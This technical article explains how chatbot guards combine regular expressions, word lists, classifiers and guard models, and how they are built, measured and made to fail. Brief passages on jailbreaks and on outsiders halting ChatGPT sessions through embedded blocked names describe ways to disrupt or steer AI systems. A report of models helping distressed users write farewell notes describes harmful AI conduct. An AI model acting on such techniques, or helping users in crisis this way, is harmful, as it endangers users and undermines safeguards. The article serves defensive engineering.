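# Layered guards for chatbots: combining classifiers, pattern rules and prewritten replies around a generative model

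## What a layered guard is and what it has to catch

A layered guard is a set of checks and prewritten replies that developers place around a generative language model, the part of a chatbot that composes new text. Some checks run on the user's message, and others run on the model's reply before it is sent. When a check finds something the developers decided not to leave to the model, the chatbot sends a reply that a person wrote or approved beforehand. Cloud companies now sell such guards ready-made. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists content filters, denied topics, word filters and filters for sensitive information, which customers can combine and apply to both prompts and responses. AWS requires a guard to have at least one filter and a message to show the user when something is blocked.

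### One message through the stack

Suppose someone types to a general-purpose chatbot: "my back is killing me, can I double my painkillers if I skip the wine tonight?"

The message first reaches the pattern layer, the part of the guard that matches text against regular expressions (formulas that describe strings of characters), word lists or a grammar. Matching is almost instant and always gives the same result for the same text, but it checks only the wording, not the meaning. A crude list of violent words would stop this message because it contains "killing", but a more careful list would let it through.

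The next layer is the offensive-content classifier, a trained model that scores how likely a message is to be abusive, sexual, hateful or otherwise unwanted. Developers choose a threshold, and the classifier flags any message that scores above it. The painkiller question is polite, so it scores low, and a guard with only these two layers would pass it to the generative model. Many developers therefore add a guard model, which is a language model used as a classifier, often with the policy supplied as written text. A policy with a line about doses of medicine would cover this question. *LPG* (2026) describes lightweight guard models as the dominant defence for customer-facing chatbots.

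When the guard raises a flag, the chatbot bypasses the generative model and picks a curated response, which is any reply that people wrote or approved in advance. A persona-based reply is a curated response that answers a known question, such as what the bot's favourite film is, in the bot's fixed character. An evasive answer is a generic reply that declines or changes the subject without addressing the request. The chatbot should decline the painkiller question, preferably referring the user to a pharmacist.

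The checks described so far are input checks, which read the user's message. If they all miss, the generative model drafts an answer, and an output check reads the draft before the user does. A draft that names a dose is easier to recognise than the polite question that prompted it. If the output check flags the draft, the chatbot sends the curated response instead. One guard model can do both the input and output checks. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses the same language model for both, and gives the output check a list of what replies should look like as well as a list of what to block. It treats the output check as the last chance to stop a bad reply when an attack has already influenced the chatbot.

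A guard adds a delay, called latency, before the user gets a reply. This delay differs greatly between layers. In the measurements in *LPG*, guard models were more than ten times slower when they wrote out a chain of reasoning. Developers limit latency with a cascade, in which fast checks settle clear cases and pass uncertain ones to slower checks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a cascade that the company runs itself. For subjects such as self-harm and biology, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and a slower reasoning model reviews only that.

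### Counting flags and misses

Every check misses some messages that needed intervention and flags some that did not. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of moderation models, includes an example of the second error. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two openly available language models, both flag a sentence in which the writer recalls that coming out to their parents was very hard and also freeing.

The rates in the table come from a check that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has run since June 2026. After each reply, the system gives Claude a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation so far. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that with Claude Fable 5, this check catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The table applies these two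 rates to 10,000 conversations, of which 100 need intervention, a number made up for the example.

| | Needed intervention | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 78 | 99 | 177 |
| Not flagged | 22 | 9,801 | 9,823 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Coverage, which statisticians call recall, is the share of cases needing intervention that the guard catches (78 of 100, or 78%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that needed intervention (78 of 177, or 44%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the guard flags (99 of 9,900, or 1%).

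More than half of these flags are wrong, even with a false-positive rate of 1%, because harmless conversations outnumber the rest by 99 to 1. If 500 conversations needed intervention instead of 100, the same detector's precision would rise to 80%. Precision measured on one chatbot is therefore a poor guide to precision on another with different users. Accuracy is even less useful, because a guard that flags nothing would be right 99% of the time in the first case. The 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, so it leaves out any harm that both miss.

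### Why developers stopped relying on the model alone

Neural chatbots of the late 2010s learned to converse from large collections of online talk, including Reddit and Twitter posts. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, a 2021 survey, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues at Facebook, Heriot-Watt University and elsewhere point out that the models repeat and even amplify the derogatory associations in their data, and that developers had only early, partial methods for controlling what the models generate.

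Cleaning the training data had limited success. The survey cites a 2018 experiment in which Cercas Curry and Rieser trained a model on filtered conversations. It produced less offensive text, but its replies to abuse could still read as flirtation, and sometimes as counter-attack. In 2020 Xu and colleagues compared several remedies, including cleaner training data, extra training on how to respond to offensive users, and blocking particular words during generation. The most successful overall was also the simplest. A classifier reads both sides of the conversation, and the bot sends a canned reply whenever the classifier flags either side. *SafetyKit* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) highlights that result in a later version of the survey, which includes a set of testing tools.

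Developers worried about invented details as well as offence. *THAURUS*, by Estecha-Garitagoitia, Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues, describes a 2023 chatbot from the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid whose neural generators greeted users with invented names and preferences. The team had a scripted module handle the opening turns instead.

Safety training has made the models much better since then. In Anthropic's tests on single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, its three Claude 4.5 models of late 2025 responded appropriately 98.6% to 99.3% of the time. In longer conversations, the rate was 86% for Opus 4.5 and 78% for the smaller Sonnet 4.5. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a test by the nonprofit Transluce, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in a mental-health crisis. Leading models encouraged suicide less often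 than earlier ones had, but most were still too willing to help with things like farewell notes when the user was apparently in distress.

Developers now train the model to be safe and also put a guard around it, an approach OpenAI calls defence in depth. In some recent launches, reasoning about safety took up as much as 16% of the total computing power.

### The Alexa Prize and Edina

Much of the public record on layered guards comes from the Alexa Prize, a university competition that Amazon announced in September 2016 and ran for five rounds, the last in 2023. Teams built "socialbots", chatbots meant to hold a coherent and engaging 20-minute conversation on subjects such as sports, politics and entertainment. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) describes the first year from Amazon's side. A user said "Alexa, let's chat", Amazon picked a socialbot at random without revealing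 which, and the user gave it one to five stars at the end. Amazon transcribed the speech, so the socialbots received only text. Users talked to them for more than 40,000 hours between May and November 2017. Amazon supplied a list of offensive words and watched for offensive replies, and a socialbot that produced one went offline for at least six hours. Teams therefore had to avoid offensive replies, which lost them traffic, without making their socialbots dull, which presumably lowered their ratings. *Advancing open domain dialog* reports that by the fifth round Amazon was also supplying offensive-content classifiers and a language model with 20 billion parameters. The best weekly average rating that year was 3.50.

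Edina, the University of Edinburgh's 2017 socialbot, is an early example of a layered guard. It arranged its components in a priority queue, with hand-written rules at the front (Krause, Damonte and colleagues, 2017, *Edina*). A rule produced a reply only when it exactly matched the user's words. The rules covered the bot's identity and tastes, changes of topic, and sensitive subjects. If a user mentioned suicide, cancer or the death of someone close, the bot gave a helpline where possible. It answered offensive words with a firm line such as "This kind of talk makes me uncomfortable, let's talk about something else."

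When no rule matched, Edina searched a bank of about 24,000 conversations written by crowdworkers, each playing both speakers. The search compared the user's words with the lines that came before each stored reply, gave rare words much more weight, and assigned the best match a confidence score. If the score was below 0.5, the search returned nothing. The bot could then ask a question to steer the user back to a topic it could handle, but no more than once in five turns. If it didn't ask a question, a neural network generated a reply, which it could always do, though the replies were often vague. A profanity filter screened the output, and the bot had a small stock of interesting facts to use if every other component failed.

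The queue ranks components by how much control people had over the wording, but the drawback was limited coverage. The rules supplied only 16% of the replies, while the search supplied 46%, the neural network 21% and the steering questions 17%. The confidence score was modestly useful. On a five-point scale, human judges gave the search's replies an average of 3.08, compared with 3.60 for those with confidence above 0.7 and 4.09 for replies written by crowdworkers. These averages come from about 200 judgements, and the correlation between confidence and quality was only 0.26.

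*Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a quite different hierarchy in Ryt AI, a retail bank's assistant. A language model with extra training as a guard screens each message for problems such as harmful language, privacy breaches and political content. An intent classifier then works out what the customer wants, and agents built on language models make the payment or answer the question. Language models therefore do the ordinary work as well as the guarding, whereas in Edina the generator was close to the last resort.

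### Three kinds of harm

A guard needs a list of things to catch. Dinan and colleagues sort the harms by what the chatbot does wrong.

In the first, the *instigator effect*, the chatbot itself produces offensive content. The standard example is Tay, which Microsoft launched in March 2016 and soon shut down because of its offensive messages. What counts as offensive depends on the audience. Alana, an Alexa Prize socialbot, once read out a news item saying that Santa Claus was definitely dead, which a parent might object to but a word list would not catch.

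The *yea-sayer effect* occurs when a chatbot agrees with a user's offensive content or responds to it inappropriately in some other way. It is also called the ELIZA effect, after the early chatbot that turned users' own phrases back on them. "I agree with you!" looks harmless on its own but is harmful as a reply to a hateful message, so an output check that reads only the reply cannot detect the harm. The task is hard even with the whole exchange in view. Dinan and colleagues cite work in which human annotators could barely agree on whether one message endorsed another, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

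The *impostor effect* is unsafe advice in a situation that calls for an expert. In one test, a person taking OxyContin, a strong opioid, asked Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks they could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the person concluded that drinking was fine until then. The researchers rated the potential harm as death, although nothing in the exchange was rude. In the 2022 version of the taxonomy, this category also includes false impressions of what the chatbot is, so the guard has to handle questions like "are you human?" as well.

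Only the instigator effect lends itself to word lists and toxicity scores. Dinan and colleagues argue that better data and models might reduce it, whereas the other two effects require the system to recognise the situation it is in. Their taxonomy deliberately excludes leaks of personal information, which commercial guards now cover, and has no category for rudeness by the user. An insult to the bot counts as a harm only if the bot responds badly, so figures on "toxic" traffic may include messages that are not harms under this taxonomy.

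### How much traffic is at stake

The Madrid team has reported flagging rates for two socialbots, and they differ by a factor of about six. In Genuine2, its socialbot for the fourth Alexa Prize, pattern rules flagged 3.15% of 645,000 turns (a turn is one message in a conversation), or roughly 20,000. For THAURUS, in the fifth round, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues used Detoxify, an open-source classifier, which labelled as toxic almost 20% of the turns that had user ratings.

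The detector changed between the two rounds, and the second figure covers only rated turns, so the sixfold increase surely does not come only from Alexa users becoming ruder. The team also checked some of the sensitive cases by hand. In many of them, the user just wanted to voice an opinion or was swearing about other people, not at the bot.

By running two detectors over the same messages, researchers can distinguish differences caused by the detector from differences in what users write. *WildChat* (2024) does this for a large collection of ChatGPT logs. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does it for conversations that users of five commercial chatbots shared publicly up to October 2025. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) uses 1.5 million English user turns from 2023, most of them from a website where people try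 out and compare models.

| Traffic | Pattern rules | Detoxify | OpenAI's moderation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine2 | 3.15% | – | – |
| THAURUS, rated turns | – | almost 20% | – |
| *WildChat*, user turns | – | 8.12% | 6.05% |
| Yan and colleagues, user turns | – | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Zeng and colleagues, user turns | 2.12% | – | 3.65% |

Detectors can flag similar numbers of messages but very different ones. In *WildChat*, the two detectors' flags overlap on only 3.73% of user turns, so each also flags many messages that the other passes. The difference is greater in the data of Zeng and colleagues, where the moderation classifier's harassment and hate categories caught only 3,240 of the 31,755 turns that the pattern rules flagged. The rules target hostility and pressure aimed at the assistant, including "jailbreaks", which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions and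 often contain no toxic word. The moderation classifier flags toxic content whoever it is aimed at, and much of what it flagged consisted of requests for racist jokes and similar material.

Many flags were also mistakes. When a language model judged samples of the messages the rules had flagged, precision was 82.4% for jailbreaks, 30.0% for insults and 11.5% for profanity. After correcting for such errors, Zeng and colleagues estimate that 0.90% of user turns mistreat the assistant, compared with a raw figure of 3.00%.

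Misses have the opposite effect, but the evidence on them is thin. Among 29 turns that neither detector had flagged, the researchers found 4 (13.8%) that one of them should have caught. Because the sample is so small, the interval runs from 5.5% to 30.6%. But if the sample is at all representative, even 5.5% would mean that the detectors missed more problem messages than they caught.

Detection is difficult partly because many detectors were trained on text unlike chatbot messages. *ToxicChat* (2023) tested existing toxicity detectors on real messages to a chatbot and found that they did badly, which it attributes to the differences between those messages and social media posts. Toxicity figures also depend on the threshold. The *WildChat* and *ShareChat* figures both count a Detoxify score above 0.1 as toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a higher cut-off would lower them.

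The amount of abuse a guard faces also depends on the users. Using the same detector for every model, Zeng and colleagues found harassment in 0.54% of conversations with the least abused model and 7.21% with the most abused. Most of that difference was already present in the users' first messages, before the model had replied, so it mainly reflects who talked to which model. A team that wants to know what its own guard will face therefore has to label a sample of its own traffic by hand rather than rely on percentages from elsewhere.

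### Matching messages to layers

The right response to a flag depends on how much harm a wrong flag would do. On Claude.ai, a classifier checks live conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts, and when it detects them, a banner directs the user to human support. Anthropic can have the classifier flag even fiction about suicide because the banner appears alongside the conversation and does not replace it. The banner may offer helplines or, according to Anthropic, a short digital safety plan for getting through bad moments. A curated response that replaces the model's answer is more disruptive when the flag is wrong, so it needs higher precision to be worthwhile.

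The right action also depends on the product. Edina used rules to avoid politics altogether. The guard for Ryt AI, a banking assistant, treats politically sensitive content as a violation, and few bank customers will object to that. Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues thought it better for a socialbot to let users express their opinions without giving its own. The actions assigned below are for a general-purpose chatbot.

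| Message | Layer that settles it | Action | Mistake to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult: "you're useless" | Pattern layer for stock phrases, offensive-content classifier for the rest | Short, firm evasive answer and a new topic | Treating anger at a third person as abuse of the bot |
| Request for medical advice: "can I double my dose?" | Guard model on the input, output check behind it | Curated response that names no dose and points to a pharmacist or doctor | Missing it because the wording is polite |
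| "Are you human?" | Pattern layer | Persona-based reply stating that the bot is a program | A persona so lifelike that the reply misleads |
| Political opinion: "they're all crooks" | Guard model on the input, output check on the reply | Generative model acknowledges the view without taking a side | Agreement with a hateful remark |
| Self-harm disclosure: "I don't want to be here any more" | Classifier with a low threshold, then guard model | Helplines at once, while the conversation continues under an output check | Missing an indirect phrase |
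| Harmless swearing: "burnt the damn toast again" | Classifier, which clears what a word list would flag | None: the generative model replies as usual | Scolding the user |

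## Writing the pattern layer: regular expressions, word lists and grammars

Developers who write a pattern layer have to guess which words users will choose. In return, they get fast checks that anyone on the team can inspect. When a pattern blocks a message, they can find the line responsible and change it.

### What a regular expression can match

In a regular expression, most characters stand for themselves and a few act as operators. A vertical bar separates alternatives, a question mark makes the item before it optional, an asterisk allows it any number of times, including none, and a plus sign requires it at least once. The expression `(ro)?bots?` therefore matches "bot", "bots", "robot" and "robots". Most programming languages add shorthand such as `\d` for any digit and `\b` for the edge of a word. NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration*, part of the documentation for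 its open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails, uses `\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}` to find US Social Security numbers, which consist of groups of three, two and four digits joined by hyphens.

In their basic form, regular expressions can describe any set of strings that a program can recognise in one pass with a fixed amount of memory, as Cox explains in *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast* (2007). They can't check whether every opening bracket in a text has a partner, because the program might have to keep track of any number of open brackets, but few chatbot filters need this check.

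The matching software, called an engine, can treat a regular expression as a finite automaton. This is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a character. The engine starts in one state, reads the text one character at a time and follows the arrow with that character. If it ends in a state marked as final, the text matches.

A regular expression engine sometimes has more than one possible path to follow. For example, both alternatives in `are you real|are you robotic` match the message "are you robotic" as far as the "r" of the last word. A backtracking engine tries "are you real" first, fails at the "o", then returns to the start of the message and tries the other alternative. Ken Thompson published a different method in 1968 that follows both alternatives at once and drops "are you real" at the "o", so it reads the message only once.

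### Patterns that stall

The choice of engine makes no practical difference for a message like that one, but it makes an enormous difference for some expressions. Thompson's method never tracks more states than the automaton has, so for a given expression its running time grows in proportion to the length of the text. A backtracking engine explores paths through the states, and the number of paths can double with each extra character.

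*SoK*, a review of the problem by Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024), gives the example `(aa*)*`. The expression matches any number of a's, but the engine can divide them into groups in many ways. Three a's can be divided in four ways, and thirty in more than 500 million. If the text ends in a "b", no division works, and a backtracking engine tries them all before reporting that there is no match. In 2007, Cox timed backtracking and Thompson's method on a 29-character string, using a similarly awkward expression. Perl, which backtracks, took over a minute, while Thompson's method took 20 microseconds.

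An attacker can exploit this to tie up a server, in an attack called ReDoS (regular-expression denial of service). The attack requires a backtracking engine, an ambiguous expression and control of the input text, which any user of a public chatbot has. Slow expressions can also cause outages without an attack. According to *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (2026), they took Stack Overflow offline for 34 minutes in 2016 and caused a 27-minute global outage at Cloudflare in 2019.

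The risk depends heavily on the programming language. Bhuiyan and colleagues rate Go and Rust as safe because their engines use Thompson's method. Node.js, the usual way to run JavaScript on servers, has had such an engine since 2020 but leaves it off by default. Python has no defence and no built-in time limit, and NeMo Guardrails takes Python expressions, so a carelessly written expression there presumably carries the full risk. Languages keep backtracking because it supports extra features that word filters rarely need, such as backreferences, which match a repeat of the text an earlier part of the expression matched.

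It is less clear how often attackers exploit regular expression denial-of-service (ReDoS) flaws. In *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools*, Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues (2026) count about 60 reported flaws a year since a peak of 103 in 2020. They found 277 of 286 recent flaws on their own list of exploited vulnerabilities, but none in the US government's catalogue. Bhuiyan and colleagues complain that almost nobody has tested such attacks against real systems.

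Prevention is easy enough that a chatbot team needn't wait for the answer. Switching to an engine that avoids backtracking, such as Google's RE2, largely removes the problem. Scanning the patterns works less well. Mahassadi and colleagues ran five detection tools on several thousand expressions, and the tools often gave conflicting results about which were dangerous. Limiting message length doesn't help much, since a few dozen characters are enough to stall `(aa*)*`.

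### From 12 phrasings to 100,000

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building sentences out of named parts. Each rule lists what can replace one name, and the replacements can contain text, other names or the same name. Because a rule can refer to itself, a grammar can describe brackets nested to any depth, which a basic regular expression can't.

Gros, Li and Yu (2021), in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, wrote a grammar of the ways people ask whether they are talking to a machine. They introduce the method with a toy version, given here with shorter rule names:

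```
Question → "are you a " Noun | "am i talking to a " Noun
Noun     → Machine | Person
Machine  → "robot" | "chatbot" | "computer"
Person   → "human" | "person" | "real person"
```

To produce a phrasing, start from Question and keep replacing names until only text is left. Choosing the opening "am i talking to a " leaves Noun to replace. Replacing Noun with Person, and Person with "real person", gives "am i talking to a real person". Two openings and six nouns make 2 × 6 = 12 phrasings:

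| Opening "are you a" | Opening "am i talking to a" |
|---|---|
| are you a robot | am i talking to a robot |
| are you a chatbot | am i talking to a chatbot |
| are you a computer | am i talking to a computer |
| are you a human | am i talking to a human |
| are you a person | am i talking to a person |
| are you a real person | am i talking to a real person |

To recognise a message, a program uses the same rules in reverse and checks whether some series of replacements yields the user's exact words.

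No rule in the toy grammar refers to itself, so a regular expression can match the same 12 strings: `(are you|am i talking to) a (robot|chatbot|computer|human|person|real person)`. The grammar becomes easier to maintain than regular expressions once dozens of rules use the same list of nouns, because adding "machine" to the list updates all of them. The grammar can also generate examples for training a classifier.

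The real grammar for these questions has more than 150 rules and about 2,000 symbols, and can recognise over 100,000 strings. But Gros and colleagues note that beyond the first several thousand, most new strings are minor misspellings or edits of earlier ones.

The team wrote the first version by hand, then surveyed colleagues and crowdworkers to find phrasings they had not thought of. Each survey asked for 12 responses. Some questions asked how a person would check whether they were talking to a machine. Others asked for near misses, sentences that reuse words from a genuine question but mean something else. The surveys collected about 390 utterances from 34 people, and the team extended the grammar with those it did not already cover. About 40% of the utterances did not fit the label the survey question asked for, often because they were ambiguous or the worker had misunderstood the task.

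An utterance is positive if the bot should clearly reply that it is a machine, and negative if that reply would be out of place, as with "are you a doctor?" Ambiguous utterances were common enough to need their own label. With "are you a nice robot?", for example, the user may already know the bot is a machine and be asking whether it is nice.

### Testing the grammar on new questions

The grammar scored 100% on every measure on the dataset's main test split. But the grammar had generated all the positive examples in the dataset, so the test showed only that it could recognise its own output.

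Gros and colleagues therefore repeated the survey and collected 370 new utterances, 143 of them positive, from 31 crowdworkers. They compared the grammar with several trained classifiers, including FastText, which is small and fast, and BERT, a pretrained language model with over 100 million parameters.

| Method | Weighted precision | Coverage (recall) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100% | 47.6% | 70.0% |
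| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 84.7% | 80.4% | 79.2% |
| Label of the most similar training example | 78.5% | 80.4% | 74.6% |
| FastText | 87.9% | 64.3% | 74.6% |
| BERT | 96.4% | 93.7% | 89.5% |

Weighted precision gives partial credit for flagging an ambiguous utterance, since a bot that discloses what it is when it didn't strictly need to has erred on the cautious side:

weighted precision = (positive utterances flagged + 0.25 × ambiguous utterances flagged) ÷ all utterances flagged

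Suppose a classifier flags 100 utterances, of which 90 are positive, 8 ambiguous and 2 negative. Its weighted precision is (90 + 2) ÷ 100, or 92%, while its ordinary precision is 90%.

The grammar caught 68 of the 143 positive questions with no wrong flags. BERT caught 134 but also flagged five or six ambiguous or negative utterances. The grammar may not be more precise than BERT, because with no errors in only 68 flags, its true error rate could still be as high as about 4%, which is roughly BERT's.

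The difference in coverage is far too large to be chance, but a live chatbot that relied on the grammar would probably lose less coverage than this difference suggests. Survey participants were asked for creative phrasings, whereas real users are more likely to ask "Are you human?" than anything elaborate. A grammar that covers the common forms would therefore catch a larger share of messages than of distinct phrasings.

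BERT's positive training examples all came from the grammar, but BERT learned to recognise many phrasings that the grammar could not match. The grammar was therefore more useful as a source of training data than as a detector. BERT still misclassified some phrasings with high confidence, including "r u an machine" and "please tell me you are a person". A developer who finds such a miss in the logs can add a pattern for it the same day, without retraining the model.

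### How Genuine2 built its word list

The usual pattern for offensive language is a plain list of words. Lists scraped from the web are long and indiscriminate, so someone has to decide which entries to keep. The Madrid team behind the socialbot Genuine2 partly automated that decision. It scraped 2,600 terms, added 2,000 ordinary words for comparison, and scored the words with Perspective API, a Google service that estimates how toxic a text is on a scale from 0 to 1.

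The team next found that a threshold of 0.23 gave the best F1, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. They then raised the threshold to 0.35, giving up some coverage for more precision, and kept 320 words.

Favouring precision makes sense for the word list. An entry fires every time anyone uses the word, so including one common, harmless word by mistake could interrupt thousands of conversations. If the list omits a rare slur, the classifier behind it may still catch the message. But whatever the threshold, a score for a single word can't take account of the sentence around it.

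Nobody could repeat the procedure exactly today. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Perspective's model changed over time without version numbers, so researchers can't reproduce old scores and thresholds. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, says in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will close the service on December 31, 2026, and will not help users migrate. Genuine2's 320 words would still work, since a finished list doesn't depend on the tool used to build it, but a team that wants to extend the list will need a different scorer and a new threshold.

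### Why patterns misfire

A word list without word boundaries also matches its entries inside longer words, so "ass" blocks "class" and "assistant". Putting `\b` on each side of an entry fixes this, but the pattern then misses inflected forms. In NVIDIA's example, `\bpassword\b` matches "password" but not "passwords" or "mypassword".

Errors that depend on context are harder to fix. Another of NVIDIA's sample patterns, `\b(hack|exploit|bypass)\b`, would block a question about heart bypass surgery and let "teach me hacking" through. The profanity rules that Zeng and colleagues tested show how imprecise single-word matching can be on real traffic. Longer phrases are safer, though a filter that matches "are you a human" anywhere in a message will also block "are you a human rights lawyer?" The R-U-A-Robot grammar avoids that mistake by requiring a whole message or sentence to match, but this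 strictness helps explain why it missed more than half of the new questions.

Users also misspell words, sometimes on purpose to get past a filter. Developers can convert messages to lower case, undo common substitutions such as "0" for "o", and list frequent misspellings, but each addition makes the pattern more likely to match something harmless. Numbers also vary in format. NVIDIA's Social Security pattern misses a number typed with spaces. Its credit card pattern matches only 16-digit numbers, so it misses American Express cards, which have 15 digits, and flags any 16-digit order number.

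Transcription errors are a further problem for voice chatbots, because the pattern layer checks only the transcript. If the speech recogniser turns "are you a bot" into "are you about", a pattern for the question won't match. It is more annoying for users when the recogniser mishears a harmless word as a banned one, because the chatbot then reprimands them for something they never said. Transcripts may also lack punctuation, and the R-U-A-Robot classifier partly relies on question marks to decide which sentences to check.

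### ChatGPT's blocked names

In late November 2024, users discovered that certain personal names made ChatGPT stop responding. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the chatbot began to answer when asked who David Mayer was, then removed its text and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response." Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

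Ars Technica attributed the behaviour to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The names caused no trouble for developers who used OpenAI's models through its API, so the block was in the ChatGPT product, not the model. IFLScience found that ChatGPT would repeat "David Meyer", which suggests that the filter matched an exact spelling.

Hood's name was probably the first to be blocked. Hood, an Australian mayor, had blown the whistle on bribery, but ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for it. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented accusations against Turley, a law professor. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and it lifted that block within days. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) reports that the other names still produced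 errors at that point. OpenAI would not discuss individual cases, but said ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. Zittrain, another law professor, said he had never asked for an exclusion.

The filter was probably meant to prevent false claims about a handful of people, but although its string matching worked perfectly, it blocked every mention of anyone who shared their names. A teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. Turley complained that the company's remedy for false accusations had "effectively erased" the people accused.

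The filter also let outsiders interrupt a user's chat. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image containing the name in barely legible type could end a session. Ars Technica noted that a website owner might be able to keep ChatGPT from reading a page by putting one of the names on it. Any filter that ends the conversation when it finds a fixed string has this weakness once people learn the string.

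### Dialogue rules in current toolkits

Edina's 2017 rules produced a reply only when they exactly matched the user's words. Current toolkits still pair rules with prewritten replies but can use a language model to determine when a rule applies.

NeMo Guardrails has its own language for such rules, Colang. A developer names a kind of user message, such as "ask if human", and gives a few example phrasings. The developer then writes the bot's reply and connects it to that kind of message in a "flow".

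The examples illustrate the rule's meaning, and a message doesn't have to match them literally. According to NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, the toolkit finds the five developer-written examples closest in meaning to the new message and puts them in a prompt, which a language model uses to classify the message. If a flow covers that kind of message and the developer has written a reply, the bot sends the reply verbatim. Otherwise the language model decides what to do next and writes the reply itself. A developer's flow takes priority over the model's choice of next step, according to NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*. With the toy grammar's 12 phrasings as examples, a current model should easily recognize "r u an machine".

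NVIDIA's *Dialog Rails* demonstrates literal and flexible matching with one rule in the newer Colang 2.0. At first, the rule greets only users who type exactly "hi" or "hello". After the developer activates the `llm continuation` component, "hello there!" also triggers the greeting, and the language model answers anything that no rule covers.

Flexible rules of this kind can slow down replies, even to ordinary questions that they were never meant to handle. In NVIDIA's demonstration with GPT-4o mini, a greeting that a rule covered needed one call to the model and took 0.48 seconds, while "What is the capital of France?", which no rule covered, needed three calls and took 1.79 seconds. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* describes two ways to reduce the delay, both off by default. Developers can combine the three calls into one, or match messages to rules by similarity alone, without calling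 the model.

These products still use regular expressions as a separate check, mostly for text with a fixed form. NeMo Guardrails sends a stock refusal when it finds a match in a message, but if the match is in a document retrieved for the model, it drops that passage and continues. AWS lets customers choose whether a match blocks the message, hides the matched text or is only reported to the developer. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a business version of the toolkit, whose regex and personal-data detectors run locally without a language model. Drupal's *Regexp Guardrail*, written for a website-building system, recommends regular expressions for banned phrases, personal data and stray formatting in the model's output.

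### Which messages suit patterns

Patterns work best when the developer wants to catch the wording itself. Identity numbers, access keys and labels such as "internal use only" are good candidates, if the pattern allows for variations in spacing. So are simple commands, stock insults and the common forms of "are you human?", because many users type nearly the same thing and the right reply hardly depends on context.

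Pattern rules are poorly suited to catching requests for medical advice, since a dangerous question can use ordinary words. Political opinions vary too much in wording for patterns to cover, and recognizing agreement with a hateful remark requires the message before it. Filtering a person's name is a poor way to stop false claims about them, unless the developer is willing to block everything else about them and anyone who shares their name.

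For cases in between, a team can follow Gros and colleagues by writing patterns from one sample of messages and measuring their coverage on a second sample that the pattern writers have not seen. If coverage drops sharply on the new sample, as it did for the R-U-A-Robot grammar, the team should use a classifier to detect the intent and keep patterns for the most common phrasings. The patterns can then be narrow, because the classifier checks any message they miss.

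Narrow patterns are usually preferable, but for self-harm, a broad list of phrases can be useful alongside a classifier, as long as a match only adds a helpline to the conversation.

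## Training and calibrating the offensive-content classifier

An offensive-content classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so its developers don't have to anticipate the wording of every insult. They must choose the labels, find suitable examples, decide how much of the conversation the classifier reads, and set the score at which it flags text as offensive.

### How text becomes a score

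Small classifiers usually contain an encoder, a neural network that converts text into numbers instead of writing more text. Software splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The encoder revises each token's numbers to take account of the other tokens, so "shot" gets different numbers in "a shot of espresso" and "he shot her". It then condenses the message into a single list of numbers, h. The classifier's last layer multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

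z = w·h + b

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12.

Training adjusts the weights, the constant and usually the encoder. For each labelled message, the training software computes a penalty of −ln(score) if the message is offensive and −ln(1 − score) if it is harmless. An offensive message with a score of 0.9 receives a penalty of only 0.11, but one with a score of 0.1 receives 2.30, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. The software then changes the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over many batches of messages.

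In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook (2020) first trained their classifiers' encoder to fill in hidden words in Reddit posts, so that it learned informal English, and then trained it to classify labelled messages. They used F1 for the unsafe class to decide when to stop training. Unlike accuracy, this score doesn't count the many harmless messages that a classifier correctly labels as safe.

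### Choosing the labels

Xu and colleagues used two classes, safe and unsafe, which are enough to decide whether to intervene but not to choose between offering a helpline and firmly changing the subject. Detoxify, the open-source classifier in the THAURUS socialbot, has 16 labels. Seven are for kinds of toxicity, such as threats, insults and sexually explicit text, and nine are for identities, such as "female" or "Muslim".

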